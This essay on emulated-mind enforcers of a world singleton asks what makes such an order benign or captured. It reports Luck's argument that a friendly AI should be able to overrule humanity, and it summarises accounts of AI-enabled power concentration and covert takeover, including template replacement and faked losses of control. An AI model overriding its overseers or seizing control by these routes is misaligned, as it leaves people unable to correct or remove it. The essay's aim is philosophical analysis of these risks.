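# What separates a benign singleton from a captured one when emulated minds enforce the rules

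## How copied minds could enforce a world order

A singleton is a world order with one top-level decision-making agency that can prevent any challenge to its supremacy. Nick Bostrom (2005) set out the concept in *What is a Singleton?* as a tool for thinking about humanity's long-term future. An emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to act as that person would. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) argued that copied emulations could staff a singleton's police, army and civil service, and that such a staff could uphold either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

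### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom defines the top agency as one that can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency may have these powers without using them much. The definition does not specify how the agency reaches its decisions or whether the people under it ever agreed to it, so Bostrom allows that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

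A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both be singletons, but a singleton does not need a government. A moral code could spread whose followers favour each other in their dealings. Once enough people follow the code and can tell who else does, the holdouts may do better by joining, and the code may become universal. If it is also detailed enough to coordinate what the whole society does, the code and its followers together are a singleton. A government that ruled all of Earth, however, would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

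A singleton also does not have to be uniform inside. Its inhabitants could pursue their own unrelated goals and elect the people who govern them, as in a liberal democracy. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if everyone held back but nobody can safely hold back alone.

Even the moral code works only if somebody notices breaches and punishes them. So far the enforcers have been humans, who get tired, take bribes and have second thoughts. Bostrom suggested that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He did not discuss who would operate these technologies, but the copied minds in Shulman's paper are one candidate.

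### How far brain emulation has got

Nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causal processes behind them, at some chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would recall the event or report that it had no such memory. The distinction matters for police work because an officer's loyalty is most important in situations that nobody has rehearsed.

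Brain emulation is at an early stage. Researchers have complete wiring maps only for very small animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully proofread neurons among the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had run a fruit fly's brain in a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* puts the model at over 125,000 neurons and notes that the company had not released the part that links brain to body. The Russian article *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can one run a brain from a map of its connections?"), published in Троицкий вариант — Наука in 2026, explains that only the wiring and the number of contacts between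 cells in the underlying model come from measurement. The model gives every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure each neuron's threshold.

Some projects that advertise a digital brain are not trying to copy an individual mind. The mouse cortex in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* has nearly ten million neurons, but its builders used general databases of cell types and connections rather than copying an individual mouse. The human "digital twin" in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) is an AI model that a Stanford team intends to train on about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people.

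One contributor to the 2025 report, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks the first human brain will likely run on a computer within a few decades, though not within a few years. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* summarises a more guarded review, which identifies measuring one living person's brain well enough to copy it as the obstacle. Shulman relied on a 2008 roadmap whose estimates pointed to mid-century. His argument depends on a technology that may come late or never.

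### From one saved mind to a police force

Shulman starts from economics. A firm that employs emulations could save a worker's state when she is at her best, start a copy for each short job, and delete it afterward, so that every task goes to a fresh worker. He guesses that this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take under an hour. This requires an enormous number of deletions, though, and a worker who cares mainly about her own survival would rather escape. The gains therefore go to what Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

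The same technique could produce officials with known motives. Every copy of a template, the saved state of one emulated person, starts out with the same loyalties and habits of judgement. Before any copy gets a badge or a weapon, testers put some of the copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the running software directly. Copying makes these tests more searching than anything a human recruit faces. A recruit who has seen through one staged bribe will watch for the next, but a fresh copy remembers none of the earlier trials, so testers can repeat the same trap a thousand times, changing one detail at a time.

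If the template passes, whoever controls it can run any number of copies. Shulman describes billions of copies filling an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy and police force. Copies that descend from one scanned person form a lineage. An enforcement body (the police, inspectors, soldiers and officials who uphold the singleton's rules) might come from one lineage or several.

The copies would not stay identical, because each would be changed by its own experiences from the moment it started. Shulman's remedy is to reset them. After a short period of work, a fresh copy of the template replaces the old copy, and whatever the old copy had learned or come to feel is lost. Shulman does not put this in symbols, but we can let D(t) be the furthest that a copy's values can move from the template's in t days of work, where D grows with t. An officer who serves for thirty years without a reset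 may move as far as D(10,950). If the enforcement body resets every officer after T days, no officer on duty is ever further from the template than D(T). Permanence becomes conceivable because this bound does not grow with the age of the institution.

Resetting copies to a template limits how far their values can change, but it does not correct flaws in the template. Any flaw that the testers missed is present in every copy and returns with every reset. Resets also erase good changes along with bad ones. A human soldier may come to doubt his orders over months of carrying them out, while a copy with two days of memory has had less time to develop such doubts.

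Shulman thinks that some people already hold views that would let them consent to being copied and deleted. On Derek Parfit's account of personal identity, what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity. Someone who takes that view broadly may regard deletion as the loss of a day's memories, like a blackout after heavy drinking. Others might think that deletion is death and accept it anyway, as a soldier accepts death for her country. Shulman also cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about the teletransporter, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer favored the view that the person dies. The survey is weak evidence, as he partly concedes, because the case involves a single successor and no sibling copies. But the scheme does not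 depend on what most people believe, because copies of one suitable and willing person could make up the whole force.

Shulman argues that a government with as many as one enforcer for every other resident could observe and regulate in extraordinary detail. It could ban the development of weapons of mass destruction, limit experiments with emulations and their reproduction, and enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The method of staffing is the same for both regimes. A founder could choose a template for devotion to a bill of rights or to a ruling family, then save, test, copy and reset it. Loyalty tests would show that the officers are loyal, but not whether the thing they are loyal to is benign. An observer who knew only the procedure could not tell the two regimes apart. She would need to know other things, including who chose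 the template and what orders the copies carry out.

### Joint teams between rivals

Shulman extends the method from one government to governments that distrust each other. Two states, each run by copies from its own lineage, might both want to halt a dangerous line of research. A promise alone fails because either side could cheat in secret. Inspection is also risky because inspectors who may look everywhere learn where the host is weak.

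In Shulman's protocol, the inspectors work in joint teams, with copies from each lineage in the ruling coalition. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering and that each side can check for hidden functions. All members inspect the same sensory feeds, so none has to rely on another's account of them. Each member can independently alert the outside world to a violation. The ordinary channels carry only short, public messages, which leaves little room for coded ones. The coalition regularly returns the whole team to its saved states.

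The reset protects against changes of loyalty in a police force, and in a joint team it also protects secrets, because an inspector who no longer remembers the host's arsenal cannot help her own side attack it. Shulman expects that this would let a state admit foreign monitors throughout its territory, on the understanding that the coalition could still use what they found to punish a breach of the treaty. If enough states joined, the teams would together form a singleton, even though no one member ruled it.

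He sketches all this in a single paragraph and does not show that anyone could secure the program that houses the team. The protocol also does not protect everyone. The teams would observe and test every citizen of the world, but only lineages in the ruling coalition would supply inspectors. A citizen whom every coalition member wanted to silence would therefore have no inspector of her own to raise the alarm.

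### Why anyone would want such an order

Such an intrusive apparatus needs a strong justification, and Shulman and Bostrom argue that the alternative may be worse, partly because of the risk of war. Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Whichever strikes first destroys the other, but the retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's own inhabitants. A nine-in-ten chance of death would deter ordinary people, but a superorganism deletes and replaces its members every day, so it would suffer only a temporary shortage of hardware. Deterrence that works between human states might therefore fail between lineages whose members accept deletion, which would make an arms race between them more dangerous.

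The larger part concerns competition among the copies. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that emulations have no childhood, so their population could double in days or less. Economic growth could not keep up. Even a civilisation expanding through space in all directions at the speed of light would add resources at a rate of only about t², while unchecked copying grows like e^t. Incomes would fall to the bare cost of running, and small differences in productivity would then decide which minds continued to exist. Bostrom warns that emulations might hand over one mental function after another to specialised modules until nobody conscious was left, or might stay conscious but do nothing except work, having lost humour, love, play and art because these earn nothing. Shulman adds that competitors would have to adopt risky alterations to their minds if these made them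 more productive, including alterations that raised the chance of insanity or of changed values.

Bostrom argues that a country that taxed the most ruthless minds to protect the others would eventually fall behind countries that did not, and selection would resume between countries. Only an agency without outside competitors could sustain such a policy. He claims only that nobody has good grounds to rule out the bleak outcome, not that it is the default. He also concedes that a singleton could become an oppressive regime that is global and permanent, with no rival states left to overtake it or take in its refugees.

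### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson, an economist whose writing on emulations Shulman cites throughout, replied in 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He finds two arguments in the paper. The general one is that coordination brings large gains and shared values make it easier with only small drawbacks, so evolution should favour superorganisms. The narrower one is that for emulations the drawbacks are especially small and the benefits especially large.

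He counters the general argument with a pattern from biology and human organisations. Successful systems share values closely on small scales and much less on large ones. Values are shared more within one brain than across a family or a species, and more within a firm than across a nation. He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that takes no effort to install in every part of a large system. In a real mind, values may be harder to separate from everything else, and they may also diverge when parts of a system adapt to different circumstances. Finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort, and even agents with identical values can coordinate badly.

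The pattern comes from creatures that nobody could copy or reset, which weakens it as evidence about emulations. One round of tests on a template covers every copy later made from it, so the cost per officer could be tiny. Hanson's point about expense is stronger when the template has to change, and his second objection explains why it would. Copies that live only briefly innovate less. If they live longer and specialise, there may be no way to merge what each has learned back into one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Shulman's partial answer is to take a new snapshot once a copy has learned something useful, but that snapshot is a new template and has to be tested again. This would be a serious problem for an enforcement body, because officers who forget everything each week will fall behind smugglers who keep learning, but letting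 officers remember may allow them to drift from the template that was tested.

Hanson also thinks that making emulated minds more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have already adapted human minds for loyal teams.

His last objection is that property rights, contracts and trade already secure most of the gains that Shulman attributes to superorganisms. An emulation could agree, before its creation, to start life with certain resources and to die when it can no longer pay to run. He observes that farmers have long faced starvation if their land failed to feed them. Such deals would create some selection for minds that accept them peacefully, but far less than selection for devotion to a superorganism. He grants that the workers in one trade might all be copies of the same highly trained emulation and so would coordinate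 a bit better, but he sees no reason for the effect to reach the scale of a civilisation.

If he is right, the economics of copying would not produce a singleton by itself, and a world of emulations would contain many lineages and firms that deal with one another under law. Somebody would still have to enforce that law. Hanson says in his Overcoming Bias post that emulations would need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement by copies of other emulations. Officers whose motives an employer has tested a thousand times would be attractive for upholding those rights, whether or not the rest of the economy consisted of superorganisms. A reader who commented under the post observed that the copies could differ in other ways as long as they put a command hierarchy's needs above their own lives.

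Most of Hanson's case is therefore about whether copied minds would drift into a world order, and much less of it is about whether somebody could build one. That leaves the question of what a founding coalition, meaning the states, firms or people who set up a singleton and its enforcement body, would do on purpose and what it would sacrifice to do it. The drawbacks Hanson describes would be smallest for a coalition that gave its enforcers a short list of things to prevent. They would be largest for one that wanted its enforcers to supervise everything, though a coalition bent on total control might still accept them.

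## What makes a world order benign or captured

Almost any founding coalition would call its singleton benign and could probably cite true facts in support. It might point to a century without war, the treaty that set up the order, or polls in which nearly everyone approves. These facts bear on different questions, and an order can do well on one and badly on the rest.

### Four questions about a world order

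People tend to look first at results, meaning whether those who live under the order are safe, fed and able to get on with their lives. Origin is whether the order came about by agreement or by conquest and fraud. Legitimacy is the right to make and enforce rules now. Correctability is whether the people under the rules can get a decision reversed, an official removed or a rule changed.

A world order may be good in its origin, its conduct or its openness to correction without being good in all three. A conqueror's grandson may govern well. A world parliament that began with a fair vote may later persecute some of its voters, but that doesn't make its origin unfair. A wasteful government that loses the next election was correctable even while it governed badly.

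Legitimacy is the hardest of these to pin down. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) gives an account of it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council. On this account, an institution has the right to rule if its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if the people subject to the rules have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that does not depend on approving of each rule. A club member, for example, has such a reason because she agreed to the club's rules when she joined.

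They distinguish this right from the widespread belief that an institution has it. An order that controlled what people heard could produce the belief without having the right, so polls are weak evidence of legitimacy. They also distinguish legitimacy from justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and if each supported only institutions that seemed fully just, they would rarely support the same one. Progress toward justice also needs working institutions, so refusing to support an imperfect one would be self-defeating.

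### What the two words mean

A singleton is benign if its power is limited, justified to those who live under it, and correctable by them. It is captured if it is accountable to only some of the people it governs. Both definitions depend mainly on legitimacy and correctability. Results matter as a minimum standard, because nobody could justify an order to the people it starves or enslaves. How a singleton arose is evidence about who is likely to control it, but is not part of either definition.

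Here, a singleton answers to a person if she can, on the same terms as everyone else, start a process that may force the top agency to change what it does. She does not have to win, but a petition that the agency is free to ignore does not count, even if it has granted every petition so far. A benign singleton must answer to everyone it governs and no one else, and it must also have limits and a justification. A singleton that answers to some of the people it governs but not all is captured.

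C could also be empty, as it would be if the enforcers carried out a fixed text that nobody, including its writers, could amend. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, a large and lasting reduction in the range of futures that remain likely. Such an order is not benign, because nobody can correct it, but nobody has captured it either. The difference between this order and a captured one matters less the more the text favours its writers.

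The officers themselves belong to G, which raises a voting problem that human police forces do not. Shulman imagined as many enforcers as all other residents combined. If the enforcers have no vote, half the population has no say. If they can vote and all come from one template, they start with the same habits of judgement and hold half the votes, so a handful of allies would give them a majority on every issue. Giving each lineage one vote would prevent this, but copies that had lived apart for years would have to share it.

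### Capture at the founding, by drift and by seizure

A coalition can openly and legally capture a singleton at its founding by making it accountable to the coalition. Buchanan and Keohane observe that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries rather than to the people its rules affect. The subjects of a singleton captured this way would have no earlier, better period to compare with the present.

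A world order can drift into capture with every office and ceremony still in place. *Extreme power concentration*, by Hadshar, describes how this could happen with AI, though the mechanism is general. Elections could continue while governments came to depend on a few AI companies for most of their revenue, and so lost a self-interested reason to look after voters. In Hadshar's invented scenario, an AI company secures three of the nine seats on a government council and supplies the council's advisers and security systems. A few years later, its executives could seize the council outright but don't need to, because systems controlled by them and by an allied company's executives draft most proposals, evaluate the options and determine what other members get to read.

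Resets do little against this kind of capture. They keep each officer close to the template, but drift can still occur among the people who write her orders, in the information she receives, or through small changes from one template to the next. An officer who returns to the same saved state every week may loyally enforce a law whose meaning has changed completely.

A later seizure of power is sudden. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs distinguish gradual and rapid ways of gaining an advantage in AI from instantaneous ones, such as hacking the systems, giving them specific loyalties or taking control of them by force. Copied officers would be very vulnerable to instantaneous seizure. If the enforcement body limits drift by resetting every officer to a template within T days, anyone who secretly replaces the template will command the whole force T days later.

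Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when people can no longer meaningfully contest or reverse it. They point out that rulers in the past have needed other people's labour, military service and cooperation in government, which gave those people some power over their rulers. An emulated enforcement body would remove much of that power, so capture that might have been temporary in an ordinary state could be permanent here, however it came about.

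### A standard written for a world of many states

Buchanan and Keohane reject three simple tests of legitimacy before proposing their own. They reject the consent of states because many states abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. The consent of democratic states is a better test, but a weak democracy has no practical alternative to joining the WTO, and people outside democracies would have nobody to consent for them. They reject global democracy because it would need a worldwide public that debates common questions, and no such public exists.

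Their own standard has several parts. *Minimal moral acceptability* means that an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which include physical security, subsistence, and freedom from slavery and forced occupations. *Comparative benefit* means that it must provide goods that people could not otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better without excessive transition costs.

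*Institutional integrity* means there is no glaring gap between what an institution does and its own procedures and goals. Their example is the UN's Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while it was under sanctions. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. They thought the most serious charge was that the UN's overseers had not followed the UN's own accountability procedures.

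For Buchanan and Keohane, the more of these three criteria an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. In extraordinary circumstances, an institution could fall short and still be legitimate if the alternative were grim enough and it were able and willing to correct the fault.

The standard also includes the *ongoing consent of democratic states* that respect their citizens' rights. There is a strong presumption that this consent is necessary, but these states do not have a veto, because a body that exists to restrain unjust wars remains legitimate even if a democracy waging such a war objects to it.

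The last part, *openness to informed criticism*, is needed because outsiders can seldom see for themselves whether an institution meets the other criteria. Officials must give public reasons for important policies and release the information that critics need. Critics must also be able to challenge the terms of accountability, meaning who judges the institution, by what standards and on whose behalf. If officials persistently refuse to provide information, people may presume the worst, as they would about a used car whose seller won't let a mechanic inspect it. Buchanan and Keohane add that officials behave better when knowledge about them is scattered among many outside groups, because they cannot predict when someone will combine it.

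### Which parts fail under a singleton

The institutions Buchanan and Keohane had in mind do not try to monopolise force, and they need the consent of states for their major actions. Under a singleton, no independent states remain to give that consent.

Consent is the most obviously inadequate test of whether a world order is benign. It counts as evidence only if the party giving it could have refused, and Buchanan and Keohane already doubt that a weak democracy can refuse to join the WTO. Every province of a singleton would be even less able to refuse, whatever the subject.

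The test of comparative benefit only partly works under a singleton. People could compare the order with life before it or with an imagined alternative, but they could not try the alternative alongside it unless the singleton allowed them to. Bostrom points out that a flourishing society can serve as a model for reformers in a failing one, and under a bad singleton there would be no such model. Making allowance for grim alternatives also becomes dangerous, because officials could claim for centuries that without them the world would return to war, and there would be no neighbouring country to serve as a counterexample.

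The most serious loss is openness to criticism, which depends on outsiders. The campaign groups, journalists and legislatures in Buchanan and Keohane's account mostly operate under governments that the criticised institution does not control. Under a singleton, critics of the enforcement body would depend on that same body for protection. If it watched them closely enough, it would also know everything they had found out, so officials would no longer have to fear what scattered critics might piece together.

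Minimal moral acceptability and integrity don't involve other states, so they still apply. But someone must be able to find out whether the order meets them.

Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and a real democratic public. A singleton has strong government, so it needs a different adaptation, in which internal arrangements provide the independence that borders used to provide. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it. This would make comparison easier, and criticism too if some of those societies could shelter the critics.

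Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a reason to doubt that internal checks would stay independent. He assesses a hypothetical superintelligent authority on six dimensions, including accountability, resilience and corrigibility (whether those under it can correct it or shut it down). He finds that checks which work separately in ordinary institutions begin to fail together under such an authority, because each relies on the same capacity for oversight. Human-level officers would not create the intelligence gap that concerns him, but their checks could still fail together. If one enforcement body guarded the courts, protected the press and inspected itself, a single failure in that body would disable all three checks.

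### The republican objection

Even if a singleton met every part of a repaired standard, republican political philosophers, who understand freedom as the absence of a master, could still object that nobody under its rule was free.

In Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the stronger party can choose it at will, without having to follow the interests of the people affected as they themselves see them. Pettit's later work refers to interference that the person affected does not control. A horse given free rein may go wherever it likes, but only as long as the rider allows it.

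Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this definition to a superintelligent machine that wishes people well. He argues that a dictator who interferes only for our own good is still a dictator, and that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Even if designers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone, he says, people would live at its mercy because it could harm them if it did want to. They would be free only if the machine *could not* act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a machine. Citizens can be free under the laws of a democratic republic because they can contest those laws and, as a last resort, overthrow the government.

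The argument does not depend on the ruler being a machine. For singletons it runs as follows:

1. A person is free only if nobody can interfere in her choices at will.
2. Nobody who lives under a singleton can successfully resist it.
3. A power that people cannot successfully resist can interfere in their choices at will.
4. So every singleton dominates the people under it, and none of them is free.

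The third premise is separate from the second, but it is easy to leave out because it sounds like a restatement. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

### Does freedom require that nobody could interfere?

A rival view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, is that a person is free as long as nobody actually stops her from acting. *Digital Domination* (2025) defends the republican view, but mentions Carter among the philosophers who prefer this non-interference view. For them, a kind ruler's unused power matters mainly because he might use it.

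The two views differ less when power lasts a very long time. Suppose the chance that a singleton's rulers abuse their power is 1 per cent in any century, independently of other centuries. The chance of at least one abuse in a hundred centuries is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. So even someone who cares only about actual interference has reason to fear unchecked power, unless the risk keeps falling. Shulman's resets might make it fall, if the original template was sound.

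Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denies that this has to be bad. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might become a threat. If humanity's AI cannot act against human interests, the slaughter goes ahead, but if the AI can overrule people, it stops them. Luck considers the second future better and concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody stepping in when that is right. Luck's other example is parents' power over their children, which nobody could remove without harming the children.

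The example supports the claim that domination can be worth its drawbacks, but it does not refute the republican conclusion, since people in the better future still have a master. By stipulation, that master interferes only when it should, and Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would do the same. A founding coalition would deserve even less confidence, and its subjects could not dismiss it if it proved to be the wrong kind of master.

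Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, attacks the first premise in another way. He argues that if the people have enough power to resist their government, they also have enough power to dominate any individual. In their reply, *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit describe the charge as a clash between the requirement that the law robustly protect each individual and the requirement that the people, acting as a team, control the state that makes the law. If Simpson is right, the first premise counts against every political order, not just a singleton. The objection to a singleton would then have to be about degree. Pettit allows that freedom from domination comes in degrees, and a singleton could still be worse than a world of separate states, where people can at least flee from one power to another.

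### Can the top agency be a procedure?

The second premise is close to true by definition, since a singleton is able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. But the top agency can be a procedure rather than a person or a ruling group. In a democratic world republic, it would consist of elections, courts and rules for changing the rules. Voters who dismiss a government under this procedure are not resisting the singleton, because their votes are how it makes decisions. They could even vote to dissolve the singleton, which is able to prevent its own end but does not have to.

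If so, the third premise is false. Nobody could use the procedure to interfere at will, even though it could not be defeated, because anyone who wanted to interfere would first have to win a decision under it. Republicans should welcome this. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit compares theories that base a state's legitimacy on its benefits, its rulers' merits or its people's will. He favours the last kind, in a form that gives the people control.

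Putting a procedure in charge might also satisfy a related ideal, that no one should have another individual as their master. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, compares his own view with that of Niko Kolodny, who objects to having such a master. If a procedure is in charge and every official can be removed, no individual is master.

However, a procedure depends on officers to make arrests, and Sparrow's remark about overthrowing governments shows why their loyalty matters so much. Rebellions against human rulers have often succeeded because soldiers refused to shoot, and copies that testers have selected for obedience may never refuse. The procedure is in control only if the officers will follow it against any official, including the one who usually gives them orders.

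Suppose testers find a template that reliably does this. A president who loses an election then has nobody to keep him in office, and he no longer dominates anyone. But the officers could still do as they pleased if they all acted together. One could reply that their loyalty to the procedure is so fixed that they *could not* betray it. Sparrow wonders whether a being with such fixed desires would be an agent. Luck answers that a decent person cannot want to torture a child for fun and is still an agent. That seems right, but it shows only that such an officer is possible, and the testers would still not know whether they had found one.

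A better defence is to divide the force between lineages, as in Shulman's joint inspection teams, so that no lineage can act unless the others cooperate. All the lineages might still conspire, but Simpson finds the same residual danger in any people strong enough to control its government.

Rost adds the condition that overriding an institution must not take abilities that the people overriding it lack. A citizen could follow an emulated officer's reasoning, but might be unable to follow a superintelligence's. Speed could be a greater problem. If emulations ran a hundred times faster than biological brains, the officers would live through more than eight years for every month a human parliament spent debating their actions.

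The republican argument therefore succeeds against any singleton whose enforcers could ignore its procedures and get away with it, though not against every singleton. Elections alone would not prevent enforcers from doing this.

### Kant's universal despotism

Immanuel Kant gave the classic warning against world government in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He preferred a league of free states to one power that had absorbed all the others. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a "soulless despotism" crushes what is good in people and then collapses into anarchy.

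Kant's prediction assumed officials who travelled on horseback. An enforcement body of copied minds could put a tested officer on every street on Earth, so the laws would not have to weaken with distance. This removes his reason for expecting the order to collapse, which was the only hope his prediction offered its subjects, and does nothing to prevent the despotism he also predicted.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt is more optimistic. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that history is heading toward a world state because people and groups struggle to be recognised as equals, and this struggle, together with ever more destructive weapons, pushes states to unite. An empire that refused to recognise its subjects would keep provoking the same struggle, so it could not be the final outcome. This answers Kant well as long as rulers need their subjects' cooperation.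 Rulers with an emulated army might not need it, and the kind of resentment that once brought down empires might then have no effect.

Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton must share the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. Some singletons would have these vices, but others might not. One could even be almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and leaving everything else alone, much like a force mandated only to prevent catastrophes. This possibility defeats the claim that every world government must become a despotism, but it leaves open how likely despotism is. Kant could reasonably reply that he was predicting what people do with power when nobody outside can stop them.

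### Three hard cases

**A kind ruler whom nobody can remove.** The ruler came to power peacefully, her subjects are prosperous, and she reads every complaint and usually acts on it. By the definitions above, this singleton is captured even though she has harmed nobody, because it answers only to her. To explain what is wrong, Sparrow uses Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Her subjects have good reason to flatter her and to guess at her wishes before making their own plans. She also decides what is in their interest, and they cannot make her accept their own view of it.

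Buchanan and Keohane's allowance for extraordinary circumstances might give her a temporary right to rule if the alternative were a devastating war and she was working to make it possible for others to remove her. That right would weaken with every year she kept power she could have given up.

**An elected world order can have a permanent minority.** Suppose everyone has one vote and votes are counted honestly, but 30 per cent of the population, who share a language or a religion, lose every time. If each question divided people afresh and a citizen had an even chance of being on the winning side, she would lose ten votes in a row about once in a thousand times. A member of this minority is certain to lose all ten, and her vote never changes the result.

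Whether the majority has captured the order depends on whether an outvoted minority has some other means of forcing a change. Pettit's account requires that people in every part of society be able to contest decisions. A court that can strike down a law, or a rule that gives a group the final say over its own schools, would provide this. If the minority has such means and they sometimes work, the order is accountable to the minority. If the majority also controls the courts, the singleton is captured even though its elections are fair. Buchanan and Keohane take a similar view of states, arguing that a majority that persecutes a minority does not become immune from outside intervention by voting for the persecution.

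Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, discusses how equal votes can be unfair when some people have far more at stake than others. One solution is to let states choose which agreements to enter, so they can stay out of any that would hurt them badly. Under a singleton, a minority can't opt out this way unless the rules allow it.

An order imposed by force can become benign if it later submits to its subjects. Suppose a coalition conquers the world with copied soldiers, rules for twenty years, and then holds free elections and promises to obey the winners. Buchanan and Keohane give good reasons to think that its origin doesn't permanently bar it from legitimacy. They deny that a proper founding is enough, doubt that the consent of states is even necessary at the start, and emphasize continuing consent. Later legitimacy does not cancel the original wrong, and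 the survivors may still be entitled to compensation or to a trial of the conquerors.

The order becomes benign when the founders can no longer take their power back, not when a new parliament is elected. If the soldiers are still copies of a template that the founders chose for loyalty to themselves, the parliament governs only as long as the founders let it, and the case is the same as that of the kind ruler. The point at which the founders lose this power may pass without anyone noticing. The clearest sign would be that the soldiers carried out a decision the founders badly wanted to stop, though patient founders could fake this by losing a few disputes on purpose. For stronger assurance, the new parliament would have to retire the founders' template and choose another.

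## Who chooses the minds that are copied

A parliament that retires its founders' template has to choose another, and that choice decides more than any appointment a human government has ever made. A new police chief has to rely on officers other people hired, who can stall, argue or report her. But whoever picks a template picks the chief, the constables, the jailers and the internal inspectors together, all with the same temperament and blind spots.

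Suppose that one willing candidate in ten would abuse the job and that no test can tell which. If a state hires a million human officers from this pool, about 100,000 will be abusers, give or take a thousand, and the other 900,000 can arrest them. Most societies have lived with some version of this. If the state instead copies one candidate a million times, the average number of abusers is the same, but there is a nine-in-ten chance of having none and a one-in-ten chance that all million officers are abusers, with nobody left to arrest them.

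Shulman expects the best candidates for emulation to combine productivity with suitable values and suitable views about personal identity. The police would therefore be people who don't mind being deleted, while most of the population they police would mind. They need not be cruel, but an officer who thinks deletion is like losing an afternoon may not take a frightened citizen's plea against it very seriously.

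### What the testers count as loyal

Suppose testers stage a loyalty test in which a minister orders the copy to arrest a journalist who has broken no law, and she refuses. Whether she passes depends on what the testers wanted her to be loyal to.

In Shulman's scheme, testing also shapes minds. He proposes trying different educational methods on thousands or millions of copies, building the next generation's template from the best performers and deleting the rest. Similar experiments could strengthen the copies' commitment to the group. After several rounds, the marking criteria may have shaped the template more than the person originally scanned did. If examiners give slightly better marks to copies who ask fewer questions, each round will favour copies who ask fewer still, even if nobody intended this.

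Control over the tests that screen candidates can matter more than control over the final choice of person. If a founder's tests cut a thousand candidates down to five, even a fair election among the five will produce an officer acceptable to the founder.

### Founders, coalitions, voters and chance

A founder who alone chooses which minds to copy can act quickly and knows what she wants. But everyone else has to rely on her judgement and goodwill, and people outside her circle have no way to object to her choice.

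If each member of the founding coalition chooses a lineage, as in Shulman's joint teams, outsiders are protected only incidentally, when one member exposes their mistreatment to embarrass another. The members might well agree to suppress a movement that wanted to enlarge the coalition. Giving outsiders their own lineages could help only if the outsiders had a way to choose them, because lineages picked by the coalition would just add to its own.

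Citizens could elect the minds that are copied. They would know more than usual about the candidates, because testers could put copies of each one through a staged crisis and publish what the copies did, which would also make campaign promises easier to check. The result would depend heavily on the voting rule. If a simple majority fills each of nine posts, a bloc with 51 per cent of the votes can fill all nine, while a proportional rule would give a minority of 30 per cent two or three of them. If citizens can copy themselves, there is also the problem of who gets a vote. Elections also favour people who want power and are good at winning it, which is a concern when the winners may be copied a million times.

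A lottery avoids this because people who crave the job have no better chance than anyone else who is willing to do it, and nobody can spend years placing an ally. But a lottery reliably represents minorities only over many draws. If a minority makes up 30 per cent of the pool, a single draw misses it 70 per cent of the time, three draws about 34 per cent of the time, and nine draws about 4 per cent. A lottery would also pick abusers as often as they occur among the willing, so somebody would have to test the winners, and the testers would regain the power that the lottery had taken from them.

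Open testing would let anyone submit a staged situation and see the results. Outsiders might gain most from this, since a group that the police have mistreated for generations will think of situations that would never occur to a coalition's examiners. The tests have to come after the scan, because a candidate could study any published earlier, but a saved template can't.

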